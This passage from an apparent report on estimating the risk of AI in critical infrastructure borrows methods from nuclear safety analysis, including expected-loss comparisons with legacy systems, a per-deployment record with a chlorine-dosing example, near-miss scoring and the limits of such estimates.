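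The group's 2018 analysis of near misses was also more reassuring about frequency. It assumed a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per reactor each year and a loss of $100 billion, so the expected loss was $10 million per reactor-year. For a large reactor, this comes to about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, similar to the accident cost of renewables and several times lower than that of fossil fuels. One author worked at a Swiss nuclear plant, though this doesn't show the estimate is wrong.

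Whether nuclear power looks dangerous also depends on what the assessor counts. The Nuclear Energy Agency (2010) compared accidents that killed at least five people and judged nuclear power's record very good compared with other sources of electricity, but this was before the Fukushima disaster. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* assumes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima, and compares them with the millions who die each year from fossil fuels. Death and illness make up less than a tenth of Fukushima's estimated cost in the 2018 database. Most of the rest came from replacing the lost electricity, retrofitting plants and economic damage to the public. An assessor of AI should likewise count deaths and money separately, because a single dollar figure could make an expensive outage that hurt no one look as bad as an accident that killed many people.

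### Subtracting the risk of the old system

AI often replaces something that also fails. NORAD's computers sent out false attack warnings long before machine learning, and people who sort alarms by hand miss some of them. What matters for a decision is the difference between the two expected losses:

$$\Delta L = \sum_i \left(p_i^{\text{AI}} H_i^{\text{AI}} - p_i^{\text{old}} H_i^{\text{old}}\right)$$

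The difference can be positive even if AI makes failures rarer. In this invented case, AI halves the number of ordinary failures at a grid control centre but introduces a rare failure that is much worse.

| | Chance per year | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system: ordinary failure | 1 in 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| AI: ordinary failure | 1 in 200 | $1 billion | $5 million |
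| AI: rare failure | 1 in 5,000 | $100 billion | $20 million |

The AI system raises the expected loss from $10 million to $25 million a year. For the system to break even, the chance of the rare failure would have to fall to 1 in 20,000 a year. Showing this from operating experience alone, at 95% confidence, would take about 60,000 years without such a failure. The operator would do better to limit what the AI can do, so that the worst failure costs $10 billion instead of $100 billion.

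If the operator would otherwise have bought better conventional software, the assessor should compare AI with that software, not the old system. If the old system stays on as a fallback, its chance of failure still matters.

### A record for each deployment

Operators rarely keep the facts needed for this calculation in one place, but a short record for each deployment could collect them. The example again uses the water company whose AI sets the chlorine dose, with invented details.

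| Field | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The exact task and who depends on it | Sets the chlorine dose for 800,000 people |
| Authority | What the AI can do before an effective check | Changes the dose every ten minutes, within fixed limits |
| Time to irreversible harm | The shortest realistic time, from a drill | Six hours through the reservoir, 20 minutes when it is bypassed |
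| Shared suppliers | Models, cloud services, data and update channels used by others | Same model as two neighbouring cities; the quality alarm uses its estimate |
| Fallback | What replaces the AI, its capacity and the last practice | Fixed safe dose, last practised 14 months ago |
| Tested failure rate | Failures, number of trials, conditions and near misses | No dangerous dose in 3,000 days of trials, none of them during a flood |

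The company can't count on the quality alarm or the neighbouring cities as backups, because they could fail together with the AI. Despite the clean trial, a dangerous dose could still occur about every 1,000 days, and the trial provides no evidence about floods.

The record should describe a function, not a whole organisation. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, contrasts AI that models how warheads age, which carries less operational risk, with AI in early warning, where an error could affect a decision within minutes. It also recommends testing systems together with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Thapa and colleagues want operators to measure the time from detecting a failure to containing it. The assessor can compare that with how long the failure would take to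 cause irreversible harm.

Near misses make it possible to estimate a failure rate before the first accident. Nuclear analysts give each one a score $c_j$, the chance that it would have become an accident if luck had been slightly worse. Over $T$ years of operation, the estimated yearly rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_j c_j$$

Suppose 50 similar systems run for ten years without an accident. That record alone shows, at 95% confidence, only that the accident rate is below about 1 in 170 per system per year. If operators also recorded 20 near misses scored as having a 1% chance of becoming an accident and two scored at 10%, the estimate would be 0.4 accidents in 500 system-years, or 1 in 1,250 per system per year. The scores are partly judgement, but they add information from 22 events that a count of accidents leaves out.

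Many reporting rules would leave these events out. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) warns that databases with a minimum financial loss can exclude near misses. Its example is the Fukushima Daini nuclear plant, which kept one outside power line during the 2011 tsunami and avoided the disaster that happened at nearby Fukushima Daiichi.

### Lists to start from

No assessor can fill in a record for a million deployments, so the work should begin with the organisations whose failure would do the most harm. Governments and regulators have already drawn up several lists:

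- The Financial Stability Board names about 30 banks each year that are important to the global financial system.
- The United States has designated eight payment, clearing and settlement organisations as systemically important, including the clearing house that demanded $3 billion from Robinhood in 2021.
- In November 2025 European financial supervisors named 19 technology suppliers as critical to the financial sector, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
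- EU law required member states to identify critical entities in sectors such as energy, health and water by July 2026.
- A presidential memorandum of 2024 told CISA to list systemically important organisations across American infrastructure, but not to publish the list.

These lists identify organisations whose failure would matter, but they don't show where those organisations use AI. They were drawn up mainly out of concern about bankruptcy, cyberattacks and natural hazards. A small software company that serves half of a country's hospitals might appear on none of them, and the European list of suppliers did not include OpenAI or Anthropic. The assessor also has to add military functions such as nuclear warning and air defence, and then trace each operator's suppliers to find those that several operators share.

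### Errors to expect

Multiplying uncertain numbers gives a result that looks more exact than it is. Suppose an assessor splits the risk of one deployment into six factors, each of which could easily be three times too high or too low. Independent errors would partly cancel, but the product could still easily be wrong by a factor of 15. If all six factors were off by a factor of three in the same direction, the product would be wrong by a factor of 729. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to give a numerical probability of human extinction, and warn that multiplying the same factors for every kind of AI risk would hide important differences between those risks.

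Their caution is a good reason to report ranges, but not to give up on estimates for specific deployments. An assessor can rank deployments by order of magnitude and check whether a decision would change anywhere within the range. In the example that opened this section, critical systems account for between 9% and 91% of the expected loss, a range too wide to show which group contributes more. But only a failure in a critical system or a widely shared fault could cost $100 billion at once, so those are the cases to inspect first.

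The total will be too low if assessors leave out failures they haven't imagined, which the nuclear industry's experience suggests is common. About 30% of significant American near misses between 2000 and 2010 were missing from the regulator's risk models. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) concludes that safety analysis largely underestimates losses from nuclear incidents. Testing the AI by itself could similarly miss risks that come from outside it. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* (Sornette and Ayoub, 2022) attributes 95% of the risk in civil nuclear power to external factors. Counting the same harm twice would make the total too high. If a blackout closes a hospital, for example, the same deaths might appear in both the grid's and the hospital's records.

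Secrecy is harder to correct. The University of Sussex described public data on nuclear incidents as "flawed and woefully incomplete", even though the civilian nuclear industry has decades of international reporting. Plant operators share their experience through a database that is open only to consenting members. For AI in nuclear warning, the most relevant test data may be classified, and a supplier may refuse to say which other operators use its model.

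An inspector with security clearance could keep the full records and publish only totals, such as how many critical functions have no fallback that staff have practised in the past year. Outsiders would still have to trust the inspector. If even that is impossible, the assessor should include the hidden deployment in the estimate, with wide ranges for its failure rate and its loss, because omitting it would give the same total as assuming it can never fail.
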